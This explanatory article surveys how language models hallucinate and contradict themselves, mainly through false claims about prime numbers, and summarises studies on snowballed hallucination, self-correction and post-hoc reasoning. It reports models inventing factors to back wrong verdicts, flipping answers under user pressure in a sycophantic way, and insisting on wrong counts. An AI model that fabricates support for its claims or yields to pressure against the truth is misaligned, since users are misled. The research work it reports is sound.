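# Hallucination and confident self-contradiction in large language models, illustrated by false claims about numbers

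## What hallucination and self-contradiction are, shown on prime numbers

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but either false or unsupported by the model's source. A self-contradiction is a pair of statements from the same model that cannot both be true. The two often occur together. Prime numbers illustrate both well because anyone with a pencil can work out which statement is wrong.

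### Exchanges about numbers

The computer scientist Alley Stoughton asked an early version of ChatGPT whether any pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 3. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The only such pair is 2 and 5, because one of any two whole numbers 3 apart is even, and 2 is the only even prime. ChatGPT gave that pair, but also 3 and 6, 5 and 8, 11 and 14, and 17 and 20. It added a proof that there are infinitely many such pairs. The proof relies on two whole numbers, both larger than the prime p, whose product is p + 6, but no such numbers exist. For p = 2, the smallest possible product is 3 × 3 = 9, which is more than 8, and the difference grows for larger primes.

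Ernest Davis of New York University reproduced the whole exchange in *ChatGPT addresses certain problems involving prime numbers*. Stoughton asked whether there were other pairs besides 2 and 5. ChatGPT apologised, withdrew 3 and 6, falsely claiming that 3 is not prime, and offered 5 and 8 again. When asked whether 8 is prime, it said no, defined a prime correctly and gave the factorisation 2 × 2 × 2. Stoughton then put the two answers side by side. ChatGPT replied that 5 and 8 are not such a pair because 8 is not prime, but in the same message it gave a new list of pairs with 5 and 8 second.

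A user of OpenAI's forum described a similar failure in *GPT-4 is somehow incapable of finding prime factors of 2457 correctly*, after running into it while preparing practice questions for students. The number is 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 13, but in repeated new chats GPT-4 denied that 3 divides it. One answer added up the digits, got 18, noted that 3 divides 18, and concluded that 3 does not divide 2457. Others carried out the division, got 819.0, and said this was not a whole number. One called 2457 prime. The user reported that the older GPT-3.5 had no trouble with the question. This is one person's account, and the user had not yet tried other numbers, so it provides little evidence of how common such failures were.

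Vipul Naik posted a fuller record on the forum LessWrong, with comments, of the questions he put to ChatGPT on 21 and 22 December 2022. He asked whether the product of two odd integers can be even, which it cannot. The answer began with "Yes" but then said that an even product needs an even factor, which contradicts the "Yes". The same answer later called 15 odd when it was 3 × 5 and even when it was (−3) × (−5). Naik next asked whether the product of two even integers can be odd. ChatGPT correctly began with "No", but its explanation was almost word for word the one it had given for "Yes", so the explanation probably did not determine the first word.

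Elsewhere in the log, ChatGPT multiplied 3 by 5 and 7 by 11, then claimed that the results, 15 and 77, were prime because they had no divisors other than 1 and themselves.

In January 2026, several newer models made the same kind of mistake when asked the easier question of which year comes next. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that 2027 is not next year, gave the date as 15 January 2026, and wrote in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. It then wrote that it should reconsider, and corrected itself. The free version of ChatGPT 5.2 made the same mistake and also corrected it. AI Overview, the summary Google generates above its search results, placed 2028 before 2027 and did not correct itself. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* documents a variant of the Google error, and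 both outlets found that Google's Gemini 3 model had the year right. The mid-answer corrections differ from those in the 2022 transcripts, which came only after the user pressed for them and did not last.

None of this means that current models are bad at mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how an amateur got ChatGPT to solve a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, reports that OpenAI is also at the centre of a controversy about the twin prime conjecture, which concerns primes that differ by 2 and is vastly harder than Stoughton's question about a difference of 3. Yet the quick-answer versions still make elementary false claims. Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, records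 GPT-5 in its instant mode arguing, in the middle of a proof, that an odd number and an even number never have a common divisor except 1, although 9 and 6 share the divisor 3.

### Why numbers make good test cases

A divisor of a whole number n is a whole number that goes into n without a remainder. Factorising n means writing it as a product of smaller numbers, and repeating this until every factor is prime gives the prime factorisation. A composite number is a whole number greater than 1 that is not prime.

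The oldest way to find out whether n is prime is trial division, which means dividing n by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes up to the square root of n. If every division leaves a remainder, n is prime. Larger primes don't need to be checked because if n = a × b, then a and b cannot both be larger than the square root of n, or their product would be larger than n. So a composite number always has a prime divisor at or below its square root.

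The square root of 97 is a little under 10, so we can test whether it is prime by dividing by only 2, 3, 5 and 7. The remainders are 1, 1, 2 and 6, so 97 is prime. The square root of 8191 is a little over 90, so there are 24 primes to try, which is tedious but no harder. The number 2457 is not prime, because the second division, by 3, leaves no remainder. Adding the digits shows this faster. Since 10, 100 and 1000 each leave remainder 1 on division by 3, a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 2457 add up to 18, which is divisible by 3.

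A model's claim that a number is composite is easier to check than a claim that it is prime, provided the answer includes the factors. The reader can check those factors with one multiplication. To check a bare answer that a number is prime, the reader has to repeat the whole search for factors or have a computer do it.

A short function can check instantly whether a number is prime, which is why primes suit researchers as well as forum users. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which tests whether models can judge when they need outside help, includes questions from "Is 17 a prime number?" to factorisations of much larger numbers, and provides functions that test for primality, find the nth prime and factorise. The answers need no human judge and do not vary over time or between sources, and researchers can generate endless new questions at any level of difficulty. Primes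 are less representative of questions where the model lacks a fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, because the model cannot work out such a fact by reasoning.

### How a model writes an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The process never changes earlier tokens, so a model can retract a statement only by writing more, as Claude did with 2027.

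The loop also has no step that requires a division. The model has to do any arithmetic within the computation that produces the scores, or write the steps out as text, unless its developer has connected it to a tool that runs code.

In Naik's example, the answer opened with "Yes", so the model generated every later token with "Yes" in its input. An early error can lead a model to make further false claims that support it. Researchers call such a claim a snowballed hallucination when the same model rejects it if asked about it separately.

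How much chance enters into the choice depends on a setting called temperature. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" are in play and that "No", the right answer, scores 1 point higher. At T = 1 the model picks "No" with probability 0.73 and "Yes" with probability 0.27. At T = 0.5 the figures are 0.88 and 0.12. As T approaches 0 the higher score always wins, and the model gives the same answer every time. That makes it consistent, which is not the same as right: had "Yes" scored higher, a low temperature would have locked in the error.

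In practice, temperature seems to change the wording of answers more than their classification as correct or as one of several kinds of error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried several such settings on Llama models. The answers were worded identically only 34% of the time but were classified the same way 85% of the time.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in existing text. They then use post-training to shape how it answers, often by rewarding outputs that human raters or other programs prefer. A chatbot's polite, orderly manner comes largely from this second stage. If raters favour answers that agree with them, post-training can also produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of truth. The repeated apologies in Stoughton's transcript look like a product of post-training, though the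 transcript alone cannot prove this.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. This helps because each step becomes input for the next. A model that has just written that the digits of 2457 add up to 18 can use that sum when it states whether 2457 is prime. This can fail, as it did with the forum user's GPT-4. Reasoning models are models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

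The difference can be large on the same problem. In *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong* (2026), the computer scientist William Gasarch looked for digits A to E such that ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320, where the letters in each term are the digits of a number. He found seven solutions by hand. The free version of ChatGPT, which he had tried some months before, returned five, along with the claim that there were no others. A reader reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, got the problem right. Gasarch's co-blogger tried a paid version, which wrote a program to check every possibility and returned all seven. These are single runs, and Gasarch suspects that his own used an older model, so part of the difference may come from the model's age.

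### The dispute over the word

Early research on text generation used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that included something the article never mentioned. With chatbots, which often answer without a source, the word spread to false statements about the world. Many writers now distinguish errors of faithfulness, which contradict or go beyond what the prompt supplied, from errors of factuality, which contradict the world. Calling 2457 prime is an error of factuality. The New York Times published an error of faithfulness in 2026, when an AI tool presented its own summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation from him. The programmer Simon Willison includes the newspaper's correction in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*.

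An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. In December 2024 Google's AI Overview described a sequel to the film *Encanto* that does not exist. The model had correctly summarised details from a fan fiction website. Willison called this a hallucination, and others objected that the model had done its task. He conceded that it was not a classic case, but still held that the search feature as a whole had hallucinated because it made untrue statements about the world.

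Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to check information online, thinks this sort of stretching has ruined the term "hallucination". He argued in September 2025 that it once meant material a model had made up, but has become "nearly worthless" now that people apply it to any error or imperfect summary. Willison shared the complaint with approval. Gasarch makes a similar distinction when he writes that ChatGPT did not hallucinate on his digit problem but missed some cases. Under the wider definition, it also hallucinated, because its claim that no further solutions exist is plausible and false.

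Kim and colleagues would narrow the term differently, to wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. This would exclude an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 91", even when it is wrong. They reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Other researchers want a new word. About 40% of respondents in an earlier survey preferred "fabrication", and some researchers favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive.

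The terms matter because different errors call for different remedies. Kim and colleagues propose testing an error by rephrasing the question, varying the instructions and temperature, and checking whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, the model had access to what it needed, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it never does, and the model never expresses doubt either, they call the error a confabulation, and correcting it probably requires outside information or further training. They found that existing correction methods work far better on semantic illusions. They note that the label depends on how many variations are tried, since one more paraphrase may produce a right answer.

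The case of 2457 fits this scheme badly. The forum user got a wrong answer in every chat, which looks like confabulation, although nobody tried the rewordings that the test requires. But one of the wrong answers contained the digit sum and the fact that 3 divides it, which is enough to show that 2457 is not prime. A test that marks only final answers would not detect this.

### Contradictions in one answer, in one conversation and between conversations

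When both statements appear in the same answer, a reader can catch the contradiction from the text alone. Two examples are the digit sum of 2457 and the number 15 in Naik's log, where 15 is described as odd in one paragraph and even in another. In the case of 2457, the premises are true but the stated answer does not follow from them, an error called non-entailment.

Contradictions across turns of a conversation usually arise because the user asks a further question. ChatGPT had listed 8 as a prime before Stoughton asked about it directly. In Naik's log, it wrote that 1 is not a positive integer, and two questions later that it is. When Naik pointed this out, ChatGPT defended both statements by saying that 1 was a positive integer in general, but not in the context of prime and composite numbers. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026) describes a later case from a paid version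 of ChatGPT. The argument was that there is either nothing or something, that it is not the case that there is nothing, and that therefore there is something. Asked repeatedly whether the argument was sound, meaning valid and with true premises, ChatGPT went from yes to no and back to yes, although the user had only applied pressure and supplied no new information. Such reversals are hard to interpret, since a model may write the same words whether it is yielding to the user or recognising its mistake.

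A model can contradict itself across separate sessions, and a user who asks only once won't see it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One run returned 97, which is correct. One can check that 97 is a factor without writing out the 27-digit number. Dividing 2019 by 97 leaves remainder 79, squaring three times and keeping only the remainder each time gives 33, 22 and 96, and adding 1 gives 97. Another run rejected 97 and returned 353, which is not a divisor, despite generating 3,032 tokens. A third was testing the small primes in order and had reached 43 when it hit the length limit.

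The same thing happens outside mathematics. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false. For several claims, it answered true five times and false five times, though any one of those answers could have passed for a considered judgment if read alone.

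### Three meanings of confidence

People who call a model "confident" may be referring to its tone, a probability it states, or the probability it assigns to its words.

Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean an assured tone, one without hedging. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that circulated in September 2026, in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen". The system spelled the word out correctly, with all four e's, but still answered three after every objection. It was just as unhesitating when it said its underlying model was GPT-6, so its tone gave no indication that either statement was false. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger models but had not done so in this case.

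A stated probability is one that a model writes in its text, as when it says it is 90% sure. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. If a model gives a hundred answers a probability of 90% and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can also decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know", which is called abstention.

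Users normally don't see the probability that a model assigns to its words. In the two-token example, the wrong "Yes" had a probability of 0.27 at temperature 1, so the software would pick it in roughly one run out of four. It would look the same on the screen as a "Yes" with a probability of 0.99.

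## The 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 invented factors for prime numbers

The transcripts of Stoughton and Naik show ChatGPT contradicting itself, but they are too few to show how often a model supports a wrong answer with a claim it would reject if asked separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens with 500 prime numbers, and introduced the term "snowballed hallucination" for such claims.

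### The test

The researchers drew 500 primes at random from the 2,094 between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked the models about each one in the form "Is 9677 a prime number?" They used only primes because a model that wrongly answers no tends to justify its answer, most naturally with a factorisation, which is easy to check. They ran the models at temperature 0.

When a model called a prime composite, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract the claimed factors from the answer. They checked 30 of these extractions by hand and found no mistakes. They then asked the same model about each factor in a new session, with nothing from the earlier conversation, for example "Is 9791 divisible by 13? Answer with either Yes or No." They counted the original error as a snowballed hallucination if the model rejected its own factor, and as an ordinary error if it confirmed the factor.

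GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. Asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. The product of 13 and 745 is 9685. The error can be found without the full multiplication, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the product must end in 5, not 7. The same check rules out the two other factorisations that the researchers print: 10733 as 3 × 3577, which must end in 1, and 9791 as 13 × 751, which must end in 3.

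These answers fail differently from the one about 2457, where GPT-4 gave the correct digit sum but drew a conclusion that did not follow from it. With 9677, the conclusion follows from the premise, since the number would not be prime if it equaled 13 × 745, but the premise is false. This error is called false support. The answer is internally consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the user asks about 13 in another session.

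Two more sets of 500 questions tested the same idea outside arithmetic. In one, the models had to say whether a given state had ever had a US senator who attended a given college. In the other, they read a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and had to say whether a traveller could get from one named city to another. The right answer in both sets was always no, so a model that answered yes could support its answer only by inventing a graduate or a flight.

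### How often the models rejected their own factors

GPT-4 misclassified 374 of the 500 primes as composite, and in 346 of those cases (92.5%) it then rejected the factors it had given. The often-quoted figure of 87% is GPT-4's average across the questions about primes, senators and flights. GPT-3.5 misclassified 339 primes but rejected its own factors in only 125 of those cases, so most of its errors do not count as snowballed.

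The first version of the paper covered only these two models. For the conference version, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and repeated the test on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March 2024. They also repeated the original test with the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the end of each question.

| Model and condition | Primes called composite, out of 500 | Cases in which the model rejected its own factors |
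|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 374 | 346 |
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 339 | 125 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 248 | 215 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 494 | 478 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 473 | 470 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 37 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, step by step | 367 | 313 |

The March 2024 versions called nearly every prime composite. Since the set contains no composite numbers, this could mean either that they had become worse at telling primes from composites or only that they had come to answer "not prime" for any number. This ambiguity matters a great deal in a disputed study that later used the same 500 primes to test whether GPT-4 had deteriorated.

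Asking for steps before the answer had by far the largest effect. GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37, and GPT-3.5's from 339 to 2. Most of GPT-4's remaining errors were still snowballed. The same request raised Llama-2's errors from 248 to 367.

Changing the temperature had almost no effect on GPT-4, which made 374 errors at temperature 0, 365 at 0.6 and 377 at 0.9. Llama-2 made more errors as the temperature rose, going from 248 to 314. The researchers also tried beam search on Llama-2, a method that keeps several candidate texts (ten in this case) and selects the one that is most probable as a whole. In theory, this lets the model drop an answer that started badly. Errors on primes fell from 248 to 176, but errors on senators rose from 265 to 365, and the total over the three tasks did not change.

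The researchers then made the questions harder by asking about three numbers at once, as in "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?", and kept the instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 got 352 of 500 such questions wrong and rejected its own evidence in 279 of those cases. GPT-3.5 got 214 wrong. If GPT-4 had erred on each number independently at its earlier rate of 7.4%, it would have gotten about 21% of the questions wrong. It got 70% wrong, so the additional numbers alone don't explain the increase. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had gone back to stating an answer before working it out.

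The researchers describe all the numbers they tested as primes, but the number in the example question, 2171, is 13 × 167, so the right answer to that question is yes. Unless the example is a misprint, a model that answered it correctly was marked wrong.

### Committing to an answer before working it out

Zhang and colleagues expected these errors because they thought the models would commit to an answer too early, and because a model cannot determine whether a number is prime in the computation that produces a single token.

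Across the three tasks, the models usually committed to an answer before explaining it. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time. People tend to answer yes/no questions this way, and the models learned from text that people wrote. The text most likely to follow "No, 9677 is not a prime number" is a factorisation, but 9677 is prime, so the model invents factors. Other researchers have since looked for the commitment inside the model, before it writes anything.

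Zhang and colleagues point to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used, to explain why the model doesn't go back on its "No". In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens that actually precede it, so training adjusts the probability P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) on reference text x. When the model answers a question, it predicts each token from a text that includes its own output, including any mistakes, so the answer comes from P(x_t | x̂_1, …, x̂_{t−1}), where x̂ is what the model has written. The model therefore gets little practice in recovering from its own errors. The researchers add that people publish their final drafts, which rarely show the corrections made along the way. On their conference poster, they note that GPT-4 did take back an early mistake in a very small number of cases.

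A more controlled experiment supports the idea that errors in the context lead to further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the model had to add a given word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they had planted, the more often the model got that turn's addition wrong. An addition counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically produce a new one. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before each answer were not affected.

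The evidence from ordinary prose is weaker. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but those claims were more clustered. Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so that hard topics alone would not produce the pattern, but a difficult paragraph within an answer still could.

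In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct their own errors as reliably as a user's. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. He defined the blind spot as 1 − P_own / P_user, where P_own and P_user are the success rates for the model's and the user's errors. It is 0 if the model recovers from both equally often and 1 if it never recovers from its own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The models evidently could correct these errors, since they did so when the user had made them.

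Tsui offers this blind spot as an explanation of snowballing, and traces it to the texts used in post-training. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training models on wrong solutions followed by corrections. Tsui tried something similar, and training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

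### Whether a single step is too little

The second proposed cause rests on a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind all of these models. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel within each layer, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a precise version of this limit. Merrill also co-wrote the paper on the primes experiment.

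Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate takes several bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, in the other version, at most k). A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. They proved that if a transformer reads n tokens and its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits, then everything it computes in one pass lies in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

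The conclusion that GPT-4 cannot recognise a prime in a single pass also depends on primality testing lying outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. Zhang and colleagues argue from two larger classes. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and P contains those it can solve in a time bounded by a power of that length. TC⁰ lies inside L, and L lies inside P. Primality testing is in P, and a proof that it is outside L would also place it outside TC⁰. Nobody has found such a proof, which would settle the famous open question of whether L and P differ. There is a stronger case that the flight problem lies outside TC⁰. Zhang and colleagues treat it as complete for L, which means that every problem in L can be translated into it. A TC⁰ solution would therefore make TC⁰ and L equal, and most specialists doubt that they are.

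The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve such problems easily when n is small, and the numbers in the experiment have at most five digits. There are only 2,262 primes below 20,000, so a model could memorise them and look a number up without a long chain of steps. Trial division also needs few sequential steps at this size. It requires dividing only by the 34 primes up to 141, which is roughly the square root of 20,000. No division depends on the result of another, so a network could in principle do them all at once and then check whether any remainder is zero.

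GPT-4 answered badly when it had to answer at once and well when it wrote out steps, so it had not learned to test such numbers in a single pass. This does not settle whether a transformer could learn to do so in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is consistent with the improvement, because they say it does not cover a model that builds on its own earlier output.

A lack of computing steps also would not explain why the models erred towards "not prime". Random guessing would have labelled about 250 of the 500 primes composite, but GPT-4 did so 374 times, then 494 times. It was guessing with a strong lean towards "not prime". That lean is reasonable for numbers in general, because only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and only a little over a quarter of those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are. But it produces hundreds of errors when all 500 numbers are prime.

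### Whether GPT-4 knew that its factors were false

The divisibility questions do not fully establish the experiment's most striking claim, that GPT-4 had the knowledge to reject its own factors. Every number in the set is prime, so the correct answer to every question about a proposed factor was "No" (leaving aside 1 and the number itself). A program that always printed "No" would get all 500 primes wrong and then reject every proposed factor. GPT-4 came close to this in March 2024, with 494 errors and 478 rejections.

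Language models do tend to say "No" in some settings. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reworded questions with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, as yes/no questions. In English, all five models he tested shifted towards "No". GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times when he named both options, but gave the equivalent answer, "No", 2,145 times when he asked for yes or no. Four of the five models also shifted towards "No" when he asked whether they disagreed, although "No" then meant the opposite. Braun used only legal documents, so his results make the same habit plausible for arithmetic but don't demonstrate it.

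A habit of answering "No" cannot account for the whole experiment. On the senator and flight questions the wrong answer was "Yes", and GPT-4 gave it 435 and 442 times in 2023. In the new session, it then said that the senator had gone elsewhere or that the flight did not exist. In one case it claimed that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked afterwards, it correctly said that Hale had represented New Hampshire, but said he had studied at Bowdoin College instead. GPT-3.5 did not always answer "No" either, and stood by its false factors in 214 cases.

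However, GPT-4 could have rejected its false factors of primes just by tending to answer "No" to questions about divisibility. Only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13, so a model that had learned this general fact but knew nothing about 9677 would answer "No" and usually be right. If the researchers had also asked about true divisors, such as whether 13 divides 9685, they could have distinguished knowledge of the particular number from a good guess. The flight task gives stronger evidence of knowledge because the prompt lists the flights and the model only has to check them. GPT-4 rejected its invented flights in 417 of 442 cases.

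Tsui's work gives another reason for caution. The 64.5% blind spot concerns errors he had planted. When he took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, far below GPT-4's 92.5%. The tasks differ, and Tsui did not point to the faulty step, while Zhang and colleagues isolated one false claim and asked for a yes or no about it. A model may reject "13 divides 9677" and still be unable to find the mistake in its own explanation without help.

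### Replacing the first wrong fact

If a model has the correct information but an early mistake prevents it from giving that information, correcting the mistake should lead to a correct answer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* on three newer models, one of them a reasoning model. They asked each model 200 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short and often obscure factual questions, and looked for answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. After removing hedged answers, they had 111 such answers.

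One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The model GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then gave him an employer and a city where he had supposedly demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the answer off at the name, replaced the name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and let the model continue. In a separate run, they used another wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. They also asked the question again without any earlier answer in the context. Two people who did not know which version they were reading then counted the false or unsupported claims after the name.

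With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but the other wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 items on which the model continued in both versions, 54.6% of the answers were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). This makes the drop weaker evidence for snowballing as Zhang and colleagues describe it. The models also seldom had a correct answer to return to, since they got only 2 of the 111 questions right when the researchers asked them afresh.

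Sadi and colleagues see two possible explanations. Any replacement of the original name may interrupt a story it had started, or the later errors may have been separate inventions that a new text happens to make less likely. Their selection of items favours the second explanation. They included only items whose original answers contained further errors, so almost any change to the text would be expected to lower the count. Rewording the sentence while keeping the original wrong name could show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

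The result does not refute the experiment on primes, because it comes from questions about obscure facts, which a model is least likely to be able to answer correctly. Sadi and colleagues say that the mechanism may still operate when a model has the correct information, and they propose repeating the study on questions that each model answers correctly by itself. Primes would suit that study well, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got most of them right when they worked through the steps.

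### Reasoning from someone else's false premise

*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models respond to false statements in their prompts. It has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each with one version that includes a true piece of background and several that include a false one, for 4,820 items in all. Because the false statements are supplied in the prompt, the benchmark does not show how a model handles its own earlier mistakes, which Tsui's results suggest it would be less likely to correct.

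Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with false background than with true background. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. The researchers also sorted the answers by how the model handled the false statement. GPT-5.2 accepted it in 41% of its answers, worked around it in 55%, and openly corrected it in under 4%. Its answers averaged about 45 tokens, which leaves little room for a correction, so the low correction rate may be due as much to brevity as to a failure to detect the false statement.

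Models sometimes corrected the false statement but still gave the wrong answer. In 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of answers both corrected the statement and reached the right result. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did both in 24.91% of answers, though it corrected the statement in 39.08%. Within the Qwen families, larger models made corrections more often, but false background information also reduced their accuracy more. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the correction rate rose from 7.58% to 26.48%, while the loss of accuracy rose from 4 points to 8.

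## Why a model can list the right divisors and still call the number prime

Suppose a model answers, "91 is prime; its divisors are 1, 7, 13 and 91." The listed divisors are correct, but they show that 91 is not prime. This is a case of non-entailment, like GPT-4's answer about the digit sum of 2457. GPT-4's invented factorisation of 9677, by contrast, was a case of false support.

Non-entailment is more puzzling than false support because the model writes out evidence against its own verdict. In false support, the invented evidence at least fits the verdict.

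The explanation depends on which statement comes first. If "91 is prime" comes first, the model may have guessed and then retrieved 7 × 13 = 91 while writing the list. If the divisors come first and the model still concludes that 91 is prime, no earlier sentence explains the verdict. Either the software happened to sample an unlikely token, or something other than the written text favoured the wrong word. That something might be a pre-committed answer, which researchers can read from the model's internal activity before it has written any reasoning. GPT-4's tendency to open with "Yes" or "No" doesn't help distinguish these possibilities, because in those answers the verdict was already in the text.

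### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers in five small open models: Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

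For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it. Cox and colleagues recorded the list at the colon after "step by step", the last token before the reasoning starts. They then let the model finish, and sorted 500 training questions by the answer it eventually gave. For each layer they averaged the lists in the "yes" group and in the "no" group, and subtracted one average from the other:

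w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result is a difference-of-means probe, a direction that points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state. To score a new question with activation x, they computed the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

For example, if the list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for "yes" and (1, 3) for "no", then w would be (3, −2). A new question with activation (5, 1) would score 0.71, which suggests the answer will be "yes", and one with activation (1, 4) would score −0.34, which suggests "no". The real lists have more than a thousand numbers.

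The researchers scored 500 further questions and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it goes on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They picked the best layer by its AUC on these same questions, which slightly inflates the results. The table gives averages over the five models.

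| Task | AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy when the model reasons first | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

On anachronisms and social questions, then, the probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. The probe was detecting the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong, and a probe that detected the correct answer would have got those questions wrong too, which would have lowered its AUC. The AUC still rounded to 1.000.

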